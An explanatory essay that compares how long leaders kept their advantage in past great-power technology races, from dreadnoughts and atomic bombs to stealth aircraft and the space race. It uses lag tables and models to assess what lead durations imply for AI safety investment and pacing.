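# Past Great-Power Technology Races: Whether Leaders Kept Their Lead, and What That Implies for Investment in AI Safety

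## What is a technology race, and what does it mean to lead one?

A technology race is a contest in which rival states, companies or research teams each try to develop or field a new technology before the others. The Effective Altruism Forum's glossary entry *Technology race* lists weapons of mass destruction, spaceflight and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as examples. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, the great powers have raced each other for technologies including steam warships, radar, atomic and hydrogen bombs, and long-range missiles. The leader is the side ahead at a given moment and the follower is the side behind, and they can change places.

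People who argue about AI policy often cite these races. Some say that a country must hurry because coming second would be ruinous, and others say that hurrying causes accidents. Both groups make assumptions about how long a lead lasts and what the leader can do without losing it. History can help test these assumptions, but "race" covers several kinds of contest, and two people who agree that a country is "ahead" may mean different things.

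### New weapons and more weapons

In everyday speech, people conflate technology races with arms races. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions with conflicting aims or a fear of each other. Each side has to be reacting to the other, so he did not count the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which was apparently unrelated to any other power's fleet.

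He then pointed out that a state can strengthen itself in two ways. It can build more of the weapons it already has, which he called a quantitative race, or replace them with new and better ones, which he called a qualitative race. His clearest example of a quantitative race is the one between France and Germany before 1914, who competed mainly in numbers of soldiers. France made many more young men liable for service in 1889, and Germany added 20,000 men to its army the next year. Such a race depends on how much each side is willing to spend, and Huntington likened it to a marathon that ends when somebody is exhausted.

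In a qualitative race, states compete over how soon they can field a new kind of weapon. Huntington compared it to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line, because a new weapon devalues the stock of old ones on which the leader's advantage rested. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line and France had 45. France then put its effort into steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line and Britain's large reserve of sailing ships no longer counted for much. By 1861 Britain had outbuilt France in steam, with 53 ships afloat against 35, but the French had already moved on to ironclads and the British had to start again.

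Huntington concluded from cases like this that a lead in numbers, once won, is rarely lost, but he wrote of a lead in quality, "Once achieved it is always lost." He gave two reasons for the loss of a lead in quality. First, separate groups working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. Second, several years pass between a weapon's design and its production in quantity, during which knowledge of it leaks and the rival starts its own programme.

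"Always" is too strong, at least on any timescale that a government plans for. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) is sceptical about durable leads in AI, but it notes that leaders have stayed in front for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on computer chips. Huntington himself treated the American atomic monopoly, which lasted four years, as a rare event. Even a lead that is certain to disappear may last long enough to matter. How long leads last is an empirical question that his essay does not settle.

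The distinction also matters for safety. The main dangers of an arms race in numbers are war and wasted money, but in a technology race the technology itself can do harm, for instance if a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, point out that states have far more control over this kind of risk than over whether a war breaks out. States can do the research more slowly or refuse to publish the dangerous parts. This control makes it sensible to ask how much a racing developer spends on safety.

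### Races with a finish line, and contests without one

The contest to land people on the Moon had a finish line, and everybody would know which side crossed it first. The contest to build better missiles has a moving frontier instead. This year's best missile is ordinary a few years later, and a side that has fallen behind can recover. Huntington's series of dashes has features of both, since each dash has a finish line, such as getting the first ironclad afloat, but the series continues after it.

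The difference changes what a lead is worth, and economists build it into their models. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states compete for one prize. If the technology works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets less, by an amount that depends on how hostile the two are to each other. If it causes a disaster, both get nothing. Being ahead halfway through has no value in itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in a race with no finish line. Each company's profit at every moment rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a lead raises profit only while it lasts. A company that slips to second place loses some income, but it can earn it again later.

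Scholars disagree about which of these pictures fits AI. Arbel and Tokson argue that the space race had a finish line, the Moon, while AI has only a continuing accumulation of capabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that a race needs a definite goal. They note that all countries want a larger gross domestic product, but "there is no GDP race". They see one possible goal in AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological superiority large enough to achieve world domination. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that the only lasting way to win would be to use a temporary lead to disable the rival permanently.

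So the disagreement comes down to whether some AI system could give its owner that kind of dominance before the follower catches up. If one could, the AI race has a finish line; otherwise it is a contest along a moving frontier, even though politicians often compare it to the Moon landing.

### Three ways to measure a lead

A lead can mean an advantage in time, in capability, or in how much of the technology each side has fielded, meaning built and put to use. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. Suppose there are two countries, Norland and Sudland. In 2030 Norland becomes the first to fly a missile that can hit a target 500 kilometres away, and Sudland does the same in 2033. By 2035 Norland's best missile reaches 1,000 kilometres and Sudland's reaches 980. Norland has fielded 20 of them, while Sudland, which has more factories, has fielded 200.

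Norland led by three years, measured by the lag between the leader reaching a given milestone and the follower reaching the same one. The two are now nearly level in capability, and Sudland has fielded ten times as many missiles. A general who expected war next month would care most about the number of missiles fielded. Someone forecasting who will reach 2,000 kilometres first would care more about lag and capability, and would want to know which milestone the lag refers to. Sudland may have been three years behind on an old milestone but only two months behind on a recent one, such as 900 kilometres.

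A historian could argue that France had a long lead over Britain in ironclads or hardly any, depending on the measure and the year. France launched its first ironclad in November 1859, and Britain followed thirteen months later, in December 1860. By Huntington's count, France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction in May 1861, and Britain had seven. But he counts only four ready for action on each side in February 1863, with 146 guns on the French ships and 116 on the British. By 1866 Britain had nineteen ironclads and France thirteen.

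The same thing happens in arguments about AI. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish the race to invent the best systems from the races to use AI in the armed forces and in the economy, and warn that the United States could win the first and lose the others. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that an edge in one area does not automatically carry over to another, so American firms could stay ahead in the most advanced models while Chinese firms spread cheaper ones around the world.

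Companies often have stronger systems running internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. An outsider who judges by released products sees only the deployed lead, which may be larger or smaller than the real one.

### Safety investment, and why the length of a lead bears on it

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a developer commits, or the delay it accepts, to lower the risk of harm. The definition includes efforts that fail, and often nobody finds out for years whether an effort worked.

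Emery-Xu and colleagues use a simple model of the trade-off between safety and performance in a race. A state has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is then *k* = *x* − *s*, and if it wins, the technology works safely with probability *s*. A state with a capability of 1.2 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 therefore has a performance of 0.7, and if it wins, it still has a 50% chance of disaster. The model is a simplification, because some safety work also makes a technology better. Preventing a rocket from exploding on the pad, for example, improves both safety and performance. But much safety work does slow a state down, and the model describes that part.

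Delay is the easiest form of safety investment to overlook because it doesn't appear in a budget. It helps only if the danger shrinks in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that safety knowledge improves at a steady rate *g*, and that the most capable system is a distance *D* above the level that current safety knowledge can handle. If the leader stops and nobody overtakes it, safety catches up after a time *D*/*g*. With a gap of 3 units and progress of half a unit a year, that takes six years. Some risk remains during that time because the existing system is still too capable for the safeguards, but it declines as the gap closes. Slowing AI development on purpose for this reason, alone or by agreement, is usually called pacing.

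One objection is that *g* may not be steady. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, fairly set out the argument that researchers trying to make AI systems act as their designers intend may need advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, a pause in development also slows safety work and helps safety less than it seems to.

The longer a developer's lead will last, the more time it can spend on safety without losing first place. A developer three years ahead can spend a year on testing and still be two years ahead, provided the follower does not speed up. One that is three months ahead may believe that any pause would lose it first place. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically, while rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. A leader whose advantage will vanish whatever it does, because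 others will copy the product or arrive at the same idea, gains little by skipping safety. It stays in front for a few more months but makes the technology more dangerous. This argument is weaker if a finish line is close, since a few months may be enough to cross it first.

### The two contests in AI

AI developers are in two contests at once. One is between companies, mainly American ones such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, over frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier development. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support.

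The other contest is between the United States and China. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI, wins. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the two countries are still competing in AI, but the contest for superintelligence fails Huntington's test that each side must be reacting to the other.

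Some scholars would drop the military vocabulary. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge classes AI, like electricity, as a general-purpose technology, which many industries can use and whose benefits come mainly from wide adoption. But the idea of a national race already affects what AI companies have to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed some regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt American prospects against China.

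## How long have great powers kept a technological lead?

In most of the famous technology races since 1900, the second power reached the leader's milestone within five years. The table covers nine of these races, and its last column shows which power reached the next major step in the same line of technology first.

| Technology and milestone | First | Second | Lag | First at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
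| Dreadnought battleship, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 months | Britain (13.5-inch guns, 1912) |
| Early-warning radar, working as part of an air defence | Britain, 1940 | Germany, 1940–41 | about 9 months | Britain (compact 10-centimetre radar) |
| Atomic bomb, test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | United States (hydrogen bomb, 1952) |
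| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months | Soviet Union (intercontinental missile flight, 1957) |
| Intercontinental missile, deployed | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | about 4 months | United States (several warheads per missile, 1970) |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | Soviet Union (human in orbit, 1961) |
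| Human in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months | United States (Moon landing, 1969) |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads, deployed | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 60 months | Soviet Union (road-mobile intercontinental missile, 1985) |
| Stealth aircraft, in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | about 34 years | United States (stealth fighter with supersonic cruise, 2005) |

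Britain and Germany developed radar independently at about the same time, so the radar row, unlike the others, can't use the gap between two clear dates. Its nine months are an estimate from *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) of how long Britain got more out of radar than Germany did.

A country can lose its head start in a technology and still keep a lead in numbers, as Britain did with the dreadnought. HMS Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship less valuable, including those of Britain, which had the most. The United States Congress had authorised two ships with a similar gun layout before Britain began building HMS Dreadnought, but American yards didn't finish them until 1910. Germany had its first dreadnought in service within three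 years of Britain's, but Britain still had the larger dreadnought fleet when war came in 1914.

### How much the typical lag depends on the coding

From shortest to longest, the lags are 4, 4, 9, 10, 34, 36, 49 and 60 months, and about 34 years for stealth. The median is 34 months. The mean is more than five years, but stealth accounts for about two-thirds of the total, so the median better represents the group.

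It is fragile, though, because it depends heavily on which Soviet test counts as a hydrogen bomb. In a two-stage bomb, radiation from a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate charge of fusion fuel. The United States first tested this design in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb with layers of fusion fuel around a fission core, which got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955. Brow counts the August 1953 test, which gives a lag of about nine months, but counting only two-stage bombs gives a lag of three years.

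Both choices are defensible. The 1953 Soviet device was less advanced than the 1952 American one, but an aircraft could have carried something like it. The American device weighed more than 70 tons and was useless as a weapon. Counting the 1953 test makes the lag nine months, and that change alone lowers the median lead across all nine races from 34 months to 10.

Which country led in intercontinental missiles depends on whether the lead is measured by testing or deployment. The Soviet Union flew a missile over intercontinental range in August 1957, 15 months before the United States did in November 1958. But it trailed the United States by a few months in deployment. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, lists launchers from 1959 for the United States and from 1960 for the Soviet Union.

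The median also depends on how the dreadnought row is coded. Measured from launch to launch, the German lag was 25 months, and because that row is in the middle of the list, the median would also drop to 25 months. The median lag is between ten months and three years, depending on the coding, while individual lags run from four months to about 34 years. The record does not support a more precise figure for government planning.

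In six of the nine races, the power that came first also came first at the next step. This is weak evidence against Huntington's picture of each step as a new race from a fresh starting line. If each next step were decided by a fair coin toss, the earlier winner would still come first in six or more of the nine about a quarter of the time. The count also depends on some judgement about what the "next step" is. It rises to seven if the step after the hydrogen bomb is a deployed missile instead of a test flight.

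### Bostrom's table and what he inferred from it

Nick Bostrom compiled a similar table in *Superintelligence* (2014), giving very approximate gaps between the leader and the nearest follower for six technologies: fission bombs (49 months), fusion bombs (36), satellite launch (4), human spaceflight (1), intercontinental missiles (4) and missiles with several independently aimed warheads (60). The median gap is 20 months. The one-month gap for human spaceflight makes sense only if it counts Alan Shepard's flight of May 1961, which reached space but not orbit. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability.

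He concluded that rivals typically lag the leader by a few months to a few years in strategically important technologies. He also saw these lags shrinking over a longer stretch of history. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese did.

Bostrom used these figures to judge whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world. He compared them with the length of a "takeoff", his term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project with a typical lead finishes before the next one starts, whereas over decades several projects go through it at the same time and none gains an overwhelming advantage.

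In Bostrom's example of a takeoff lasting about a year, the leader starts six months before the follower. It needs nine months to reach what he called the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else working on it. Progress is then so fast that the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months later, in month 12, while the follower does not reach the crossover until month 15. The leader could use its advantage to disable the follower's project.

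Only the six-month lead in this example comes from history. The result depends on progress accelerating sharply after the crossover, and none of Bostrom's six cases included a similar acceleration, because bombs and rockets did not design improved versions of themselves. If progress were steady, the same leader would finish its takeoff six months ahead of its rival, which would already be halfway through its own.

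Bostrom also thought mathematical inventions might resemble AI more closely than weapons do, since they need no new factories. Cryptographers at Britain's signals intelligence agency knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s. Academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. That lag of a few years falls within his range, although the agency worked in secret and the academics did not know they were in a race.

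Bostrom's table also includes later entrants, and the length of a lead depends greatly on the rival. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, seven before Britain, fifteen before France and nineteen before China. Its lead over China in multiple-warhead missiles was 37 years. A follower could also buy the technology instead of developing it. He dates Britain's long-range missile capability to 1968, when it had Polaris missiles from the United States.

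### Brow's three cases

Brow, a lieutenant colonel in the United States Air Force, wrote his thesis at Air University. In 2014 the Pentagon had announced a "third offset strategy", a plan to stay ahead of other powers through robotics, data analysis and other new technology. The plan would cost an estimated $18 billion or more in its first five years, and before the country spent that money, Brow wanted to know how long the resulting advantage might last.

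Brow compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft on four variables. The first is political context, meaning who was competing with whom and over what. The second is the country's scientific capacity, industry and resources. The third is security, or how well each side kept its work secret. The fourth is systemic integration, or how well a country fitted the technology into its strategy and armed forces.

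Germany had better radar equipment than Britain but got less out of it. By 1938 it had a radar called Freya, which used shorter wavelengths than the British system and was more accurate. Britain's Chain Home stations were crude, but the British had a clear use for them. Fearing a repeat of the German bombing of London in the First World War, they connected the stations to a central command that sent fighters up only when a raid was approaching. German fighter units each relied on their own radar and had no central control. By the end of 1940 Britain's radar equipment had cost about as much as one battleship.

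Brow credits Britain with an advantage of about nine months in 1940, and calls it more strategic than technological. He equates those months with the Battle of Britain, but historians usually date the battle from July to October, or about four months. Using four months instead would not change either median for the nine races.

Brow dates the US advantage in atomic weapons from 1945 to the first Soviet test in 1949. He argues that once the other side could retaliate with atomic weapons, extra bombs no longer gave a usable advantage.

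Stealth gave the longest advantage of the three, from the mid-1980s to 2002. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar reflection, so halving the reflection shortens that distance by only about a sixth. For this reason, most designers in the early 1970s decided that reducing the reflection was not worth the effort. But reducing it by a factor of a thousand shortens the detection distance by more than 80%, and engineers at the American company Lockheed realised that flat, angled surfaces could bring reductions on that scale. In the 1991 Gulf War, Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2% of the attack sorties and hit nearly 40% of the strategic targets.

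The end date is the weakest part of this case. Brow chose 2002 because an American think tank published its first public papers that year on "anti-access" strategies, meaning weapons and tactics that keep American forces out of a region. Those papers show when Americans began discussing the problem in public, not when Chinese or Russian defences could reliably find a stealth aircraft. Brow also considered March 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117, but he blamed much of that loss on poor planning, since the aircraft had been flying the same routes for days. If he had set the end date at the point when a rival fielded its own stealth aircraft, as in the table of nine races, the advantage would have lasted about fifteen years longer.

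Brow found that the length of a lead depends mainly on whether the rival can match or counter the technology. Leads between near-equals are short, while a sole superpower keeps its lead until another country catches up. He therefore warned that the United States should not expect a long advantage over China or Russia. Of his four variables, he considered integration and an unstable political setting the most important. He thought secrecy could extend a lead only slightly, and he treated resources as something any serious competitor must already have.

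The conclusion is plausible, but his own numbers fit it badly. He measures resources with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world's population, energy use, steel production, military spending and similar quantities. The United States was far ahead at the end of the Second World War, with a score of 0.38 against the Soviet Union's 0.122 in 1946, yet its atomic monopoly lasted only four years. Its long lead in stealth began in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union scored higher, at 0.16 to 0.17 against 0.12 to 0.13. That lead lasted because the Soviet Union put its money into air defence and then collapsed, after which the United States used its stealth aircraft against much weaker countries such as Iraq, which had scored 0.012 in 1990.

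Brow's rule can still be defended if "near-equal" means a rival that is able and willing to compete in the particular technology. But then it means little more than that leads are short when a rival catches up quickly, and it does little to help a government predict which rivals will.

### The atomic bomb by three measures

The atomic bomb is better documented than the other cases, and it shows how much measures of a lead can differ. Measured in time, the American lead was 49 months, and it would have been longer without Soviet espionage. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected a monopoly of at least twenty years. Scientists at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, were much more accurate, predicting in September 1945 that other countries could have one within a few years.

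The American lead was far longer when measured in weapons built. The warhead counts below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 | – |
| 1946 | 11 | 0 | – |
| 1947 | 32 | 0 | – |
| 1948 | 110 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 |
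| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 |
| 1951 | 640 | 25 | 26 |
| 1952 | 1,005 | 50 | 20 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 | 12 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 |
| 1957 | 6,444 | 660 | 10 |
| 1959 | 15,468 | 1,060 | 15 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 |
| 1963 | 29,459 | 4,238 | 7 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 5 |

The figures are estimates, and the Soviet ones are less certain than the American ones. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* has the same American totals for 1945 to 1950, and the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the American environmental organisation NRDC, has the same ones up to 1959. The three lists may well share sources, so a 2010 Pentagon fact sheet, quoted in Tsui's *Number of Nuclear Warheads* (2000, since updated), is a better check. It puts the largest American stockpile ever at 31,255 warheads, in 1967, so the estimate for 1965 is at least 700 too high. That error of about 2% makes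 no difference to the comparison.

After the Soviet Union broke the American nuclear monopoly, its lag in warhead numbers grew from about five years to eight, even as the ratio between the two stockpiles narrowed. It reached the 1948 American total in 1953, passed the 1952 total in 1959, and in 1965 was still slightly short of the 1957 total. It did not overtake the United States in total warheads until the late 1970s.

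Warhead totals can also exaggerate a lead, because many of these weapons could not reach the rival's territory. By NRDC's count, more than half of the American stockpile in 1959 was non-strategic. Brow's narrower count of strategic warheads is 3,127 for the United States and 354 for the Soviet Union in 1960, still a ratio of about nine to one.

These figures cast doubt on Brow's choice of 1949 as the end of the American advantage. The Soviet Union had one warhead that year and few means of delivering it to an American city. Norris and colleagues start their tables of strategic forces in 1946 for the United States and in 1956 for the Soviet Union. The American lead was therefore closer to ten years than to four, if measured by the ability to strike the other side's homeland.

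The political benefit of the American monopoly is harder to measure, because nobody can know how the late 1940s would have gone without the bomb. Brow thinks the United States gained a good deal. The bomb offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, which allowed the United States to send soldiers home and return factories to civilian work. It also gave American leaders the confidence to stay in Europe and resist the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948. But the monopoly did not deter Stalin from starting the blockade or from imposing communist governments across Eastern Europe. Brow himself quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who called the monopoly "an ineffective strategic lever" because President Truman's administration already knew that it could not last.

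Some American officials wanted to make the nuclear monopoly permanent by attacking any country that tried to build a bomb. Truman's government rejected the idea. If it could have worked, the United States may have held what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about his chapter, disagreed about whether it did. One argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing a huge territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, that American bombers would have had to get past its air defences, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

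Two forum users argued about this, and neither cited documents. The stockpile figures support the sceptic, at least for the first years. The United States had 11 atomic bombs at the end of 1946 and 32 a year later. By the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union was testing its own.

### Which races the record leaves out

Nine races is a small sample, and the races are not independent. Six are between the United States and the Soviet Union, and some of those share hardware. For example, one good Soviet rocket design affected three rows of the table. The Soviet Union tested the rocket as an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used it to put the first satellite into orbit two months later, and a version of it carried the first person into orbit in 1961.

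Famous races are also an unrepresentative sample of new technologies. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives electricity and the automobile as examples of technologies without a clear winner. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries stayed the same, and every developed country now has it. People tend to remember a contest as a race when two rivals wanted the same thing and finished close together. A list of well-known races will therefore contain too many short lags and leave out technologies in which being first hardly mattered.

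A sample that includes only races with a second finisher also leaves out the longest leads, because a rival that never entered has no finishing date. The Soviet Union had the scientists to develop stealth aircraft, and Lockheed relied on a paper by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, which American intelligence translated in 1971. But the Soviet Union chose to build better air defences instead. When Bostrom published his table in 2014, only the United States had a stealth aircraft in service, so nobody could have calculated a lag, and stealth does not appear in his list. Removing stealth from the first table lowers the median lead from 34 months to 22.

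The atomic bomb partly avoids this problem. Ord (2022) calls it "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. Only the American project, with British help, succeeded before the war ended. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had believed they were racing Germany, which gave up its attempt and has never built a bomb. When a patient is still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers record that the patient survived for *at least* as long as the study ran. By the same method, the American lead over Germany would be recorded as at least 81 years.

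## Why did the Soviet lead in space not last?

The Soviet Union reached almost every early milestone in spaceflight first, from the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 to Alexei Leonov's spacewalk, the first ever, in March 1965. The United States later moved ahead and landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, which the Soviet Union never did. The table gives the lag between the two countries at each milestone.

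| Milestone | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Animal in orbit | Soviet Union, November 1957 | United States, November 1961 | 49 months |
| Probe hits the Moon | Soviet Union, September 1959 | United States, April 1962 | 31 months |
| Human in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
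| Crewed flight longer than a day | Soviet Union, August 1961 | United States, May 1963 | 21 months |
| Woman in space | Soviet Union, June 1963 | United States, June 1983 | 20 years |
| Crew of more than one | Soviet Union, October 1964 | United States, March 1965 | 5 months |
| Spacewalk | Soviet Union, March 1965 | United States, June 1965 | 11 weeks |
| Probe lands softly on the Moon | Soviet Union, February 1966 | United States, June 1966 | 4 months |
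| Two spacecraft dock in orbit | United States, March 1966 | Soviet Union, October 1967 | 19 months |
| People in orbit around the Moon | United States, December 1968 | – | – |
| People on the Moon | United States, July 1969 | – | – |
| Space station | Soviet Union, April 1971 | United States, May 1973 | 25 months |

The United States matched the eight Soviet firsts up to the spacewalk after a median of about 16 months, and it matched each of the last two in less than six months. It took 20 years to match the first woman in space, but that delay reflects NASA's choices more than its technology, since the agency selected no women as astronauts until 1978.

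### The lead in rockets went first

The Soviet head start came from the missile that launched Sputnik. It had to be more powerful than American missiles because Soviet hydrogen bombs were heavier. By early 1961 it could put about 6.4 tonnes into orbit, while the American one-person Mercury capsule weighed less than two.

The Soviet advantage in lifting power ended in January 1964, when the American Saturn I rocket reached orbit. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* puts its payload at about 17 tonnes. Leonov made the first spacewalk 14 months later, so anyone who judged the race by firsts would have thought the Soviet Union still led.

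The Soviet lead in experience lasted a little longer. Alton Frye of the American research institute RAND counted about 380 hours of Soviet human spaceflight by late 1963 and just over 50 American hours, in a paper discussed in The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. NASA's two-person Gemini spacecraft reversed this. It first carried a crew five days after Leonov's spacewalk, and ten crews had flown in it by November 1966. One crew stayed up for 330 hours in December 1965, nearly as long as all the Soviet flights Frye had counted combined. Gemini crews also practised steering one spacecraft to another and docking, which a Moon landing would require.

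The Soviet Union flew its first crews of two and three in an adapted version of its old one-person capsule. After its first spacewalk, it sent nobody into space for two years.

### How Kennedy chose the finish line

In *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), written eight days after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". He suggested a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the Moon, or a Moon landing with or without a crew.

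The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who ran NASA's rocket centre in Alabama, thought the United States would probably lose a race to put a laboratory in space (*Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, 1961). The Soviet Union could launch one that year, but NASA had to wait until 1964 for a big enough rocket. He gave the United States a "sporting chance" of being first to land a radio transmitter on the Moon, and of being first to send three people around it, in 1965 or 1966. But he estimated that the Soviet Union could send one person around the Moon as early as 1962 or 1963 if it dropped some emergency safety features.

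He gave the United States an "excellent chance" of being first to land a crew on the Moon and bring it back. A direct flight needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one, and he doubted that either country had one. He expected a crash programme to achieve a landing in 1967 or 1968.

Von Braun had promoted human spaceflight for years and his centre would build the rocket, so he was not neutral. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, was more cautious. He conceded that the Soviet Union might have a time advantage even in reaching the Moon, and said only that the United States could "conceivably" be first by 1966 or 1967. But he also told Kennedy that the United States had greater resources than the Soviet Union and had failed to organise them.

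A distant goal gave the United States time to use those resources. NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, estimated that the Soviet Union had worked on orbital flight for about seven years, and that the United States was trying to do the same work in under three. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, he doubted that the Soviet Union had anything like that head start on a Moon landing.

The more distant the goal, the less a head start protects a leader from a faster follower. Suppose the goal takes *D* units of work, and the leader does one unit a year and starts *h* units ahead. The leader finishes in *D* − *h* years. A faster follower, doing *r* units a year, finishes in *D*/*r* years, so it wins if *D* is greater than *hr*/(*r* − 1). If the head start is four units and the follower works twice as fast as the leader, the follower wins any race longer than eight units. It would lose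 a seven-unit race by half a year and win a 14-unit race by three years.

In this example, the doubled speed is invented, and all of the leader's earlier work is assumed to count towards the new goal. Kennedy's advisers thought much of the Soviet work would not count, because both countries needed a new rocket. This is close to Huntington's idea of a new dash from a fresh starting line, except that here the follower, the United States, chose the goal.

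Dryden estimated that NASA's existing plan, with a Moon landing between 1970 and 1975, would cost $22.3 billion over ten years. Aiming for 1967 raised the estimate by about half, to $33.7 billion. Congress funded most of what NASA wanted, and at its peak in 1966 the agency received about 4.4% of federal spending.

### A late and divided Soviet effort

Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing to Congress on 25 May 1961. The Soviet government did not approve its own until 3 August 1964, more than three years later. The plan, approved in a secret decree, was to land a cosmonaut in 1967 or 1968. In *A secret uncovered*, Siddiqi (2004) describes finding the decree in a Moscow archive.

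Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet spacecraft, had been working on a giant rocket, the N1, but he had no firm mission for it until at least 1963, according to a Smithsonian Magazine article on the Soviet defeat. Soviet leaders did not think the Americans were serious about landing on the Moon. One of Korolev's engineers told the historian Asif Siddiqi that the American launch of a test version of the Apollo capsule in May 1964 may have changed Korolev's mind. The race to land on the Moon hardly existed before 1964 by Huntington's test, which requires each side to be reacting to the other.

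Cost may have contributed to the delay. According to Invention & Technology, Khrushchev lost enthusiasm in June 1963 when Korolev told him that a Moon landing would cost the equivalent of $40 billion. Siddiqi writes in The Space Review that Korolev quoted about $4 billion in July 1964 and Khrushchev agreed. Either Korolev cut his estimate by 90% in a year or one of these figures is wrong.

NASA ran the American civilian programme as a single agency, while in the Soviet Union several design bureaus competed for the government's favour, and their chiefs had powerful patrons. After the government chose Korolev's plan for a Moon landing, it kept funding a project at Vladimir Chelomei's bureau to fly cosmonauts around the Moon without landing, so it was paying for two lunar programmes with different rockets.

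Korolev also fell out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. Glushko wanted to use fuels that ignite on contact. Korolev thought them too poisonous for a rocket with people on board and preferred kerosene and liquid oxygen. A committee sided with Korolev in 1962, and Glushko refused to build the engines. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, a designer of jet engines with little experience of rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were so small that the N1's first stage needed 30.

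The first stage of the Soviet N1 moon rocket had 30 engines, while that of the American Saturn V had five. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing during a launch, the chance that at least one fails is about 5% with five engines and 26% with 30. Soviet engineers designed a control system to shut down the engine opposite a failed one and keep the rocket balanced. But they never fired the complete first stage on the ground, as NASA did with the Saturn V's, so all 30 engines first ran together during a launch.

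All four flights of the N1 moon rocket failed. An engine fire brought down the first in February 1969. The second fell back in July, 17 days before the American moon landing, and destroyed its launch pad in one of the largest non-nuclear explosions ever. The third went out of control in June 1971, and its flight lasted 51 seconds. The fourth failed in November 1972, when a sudden engine shutdown sent a pressure surge through its pipes and burst them.

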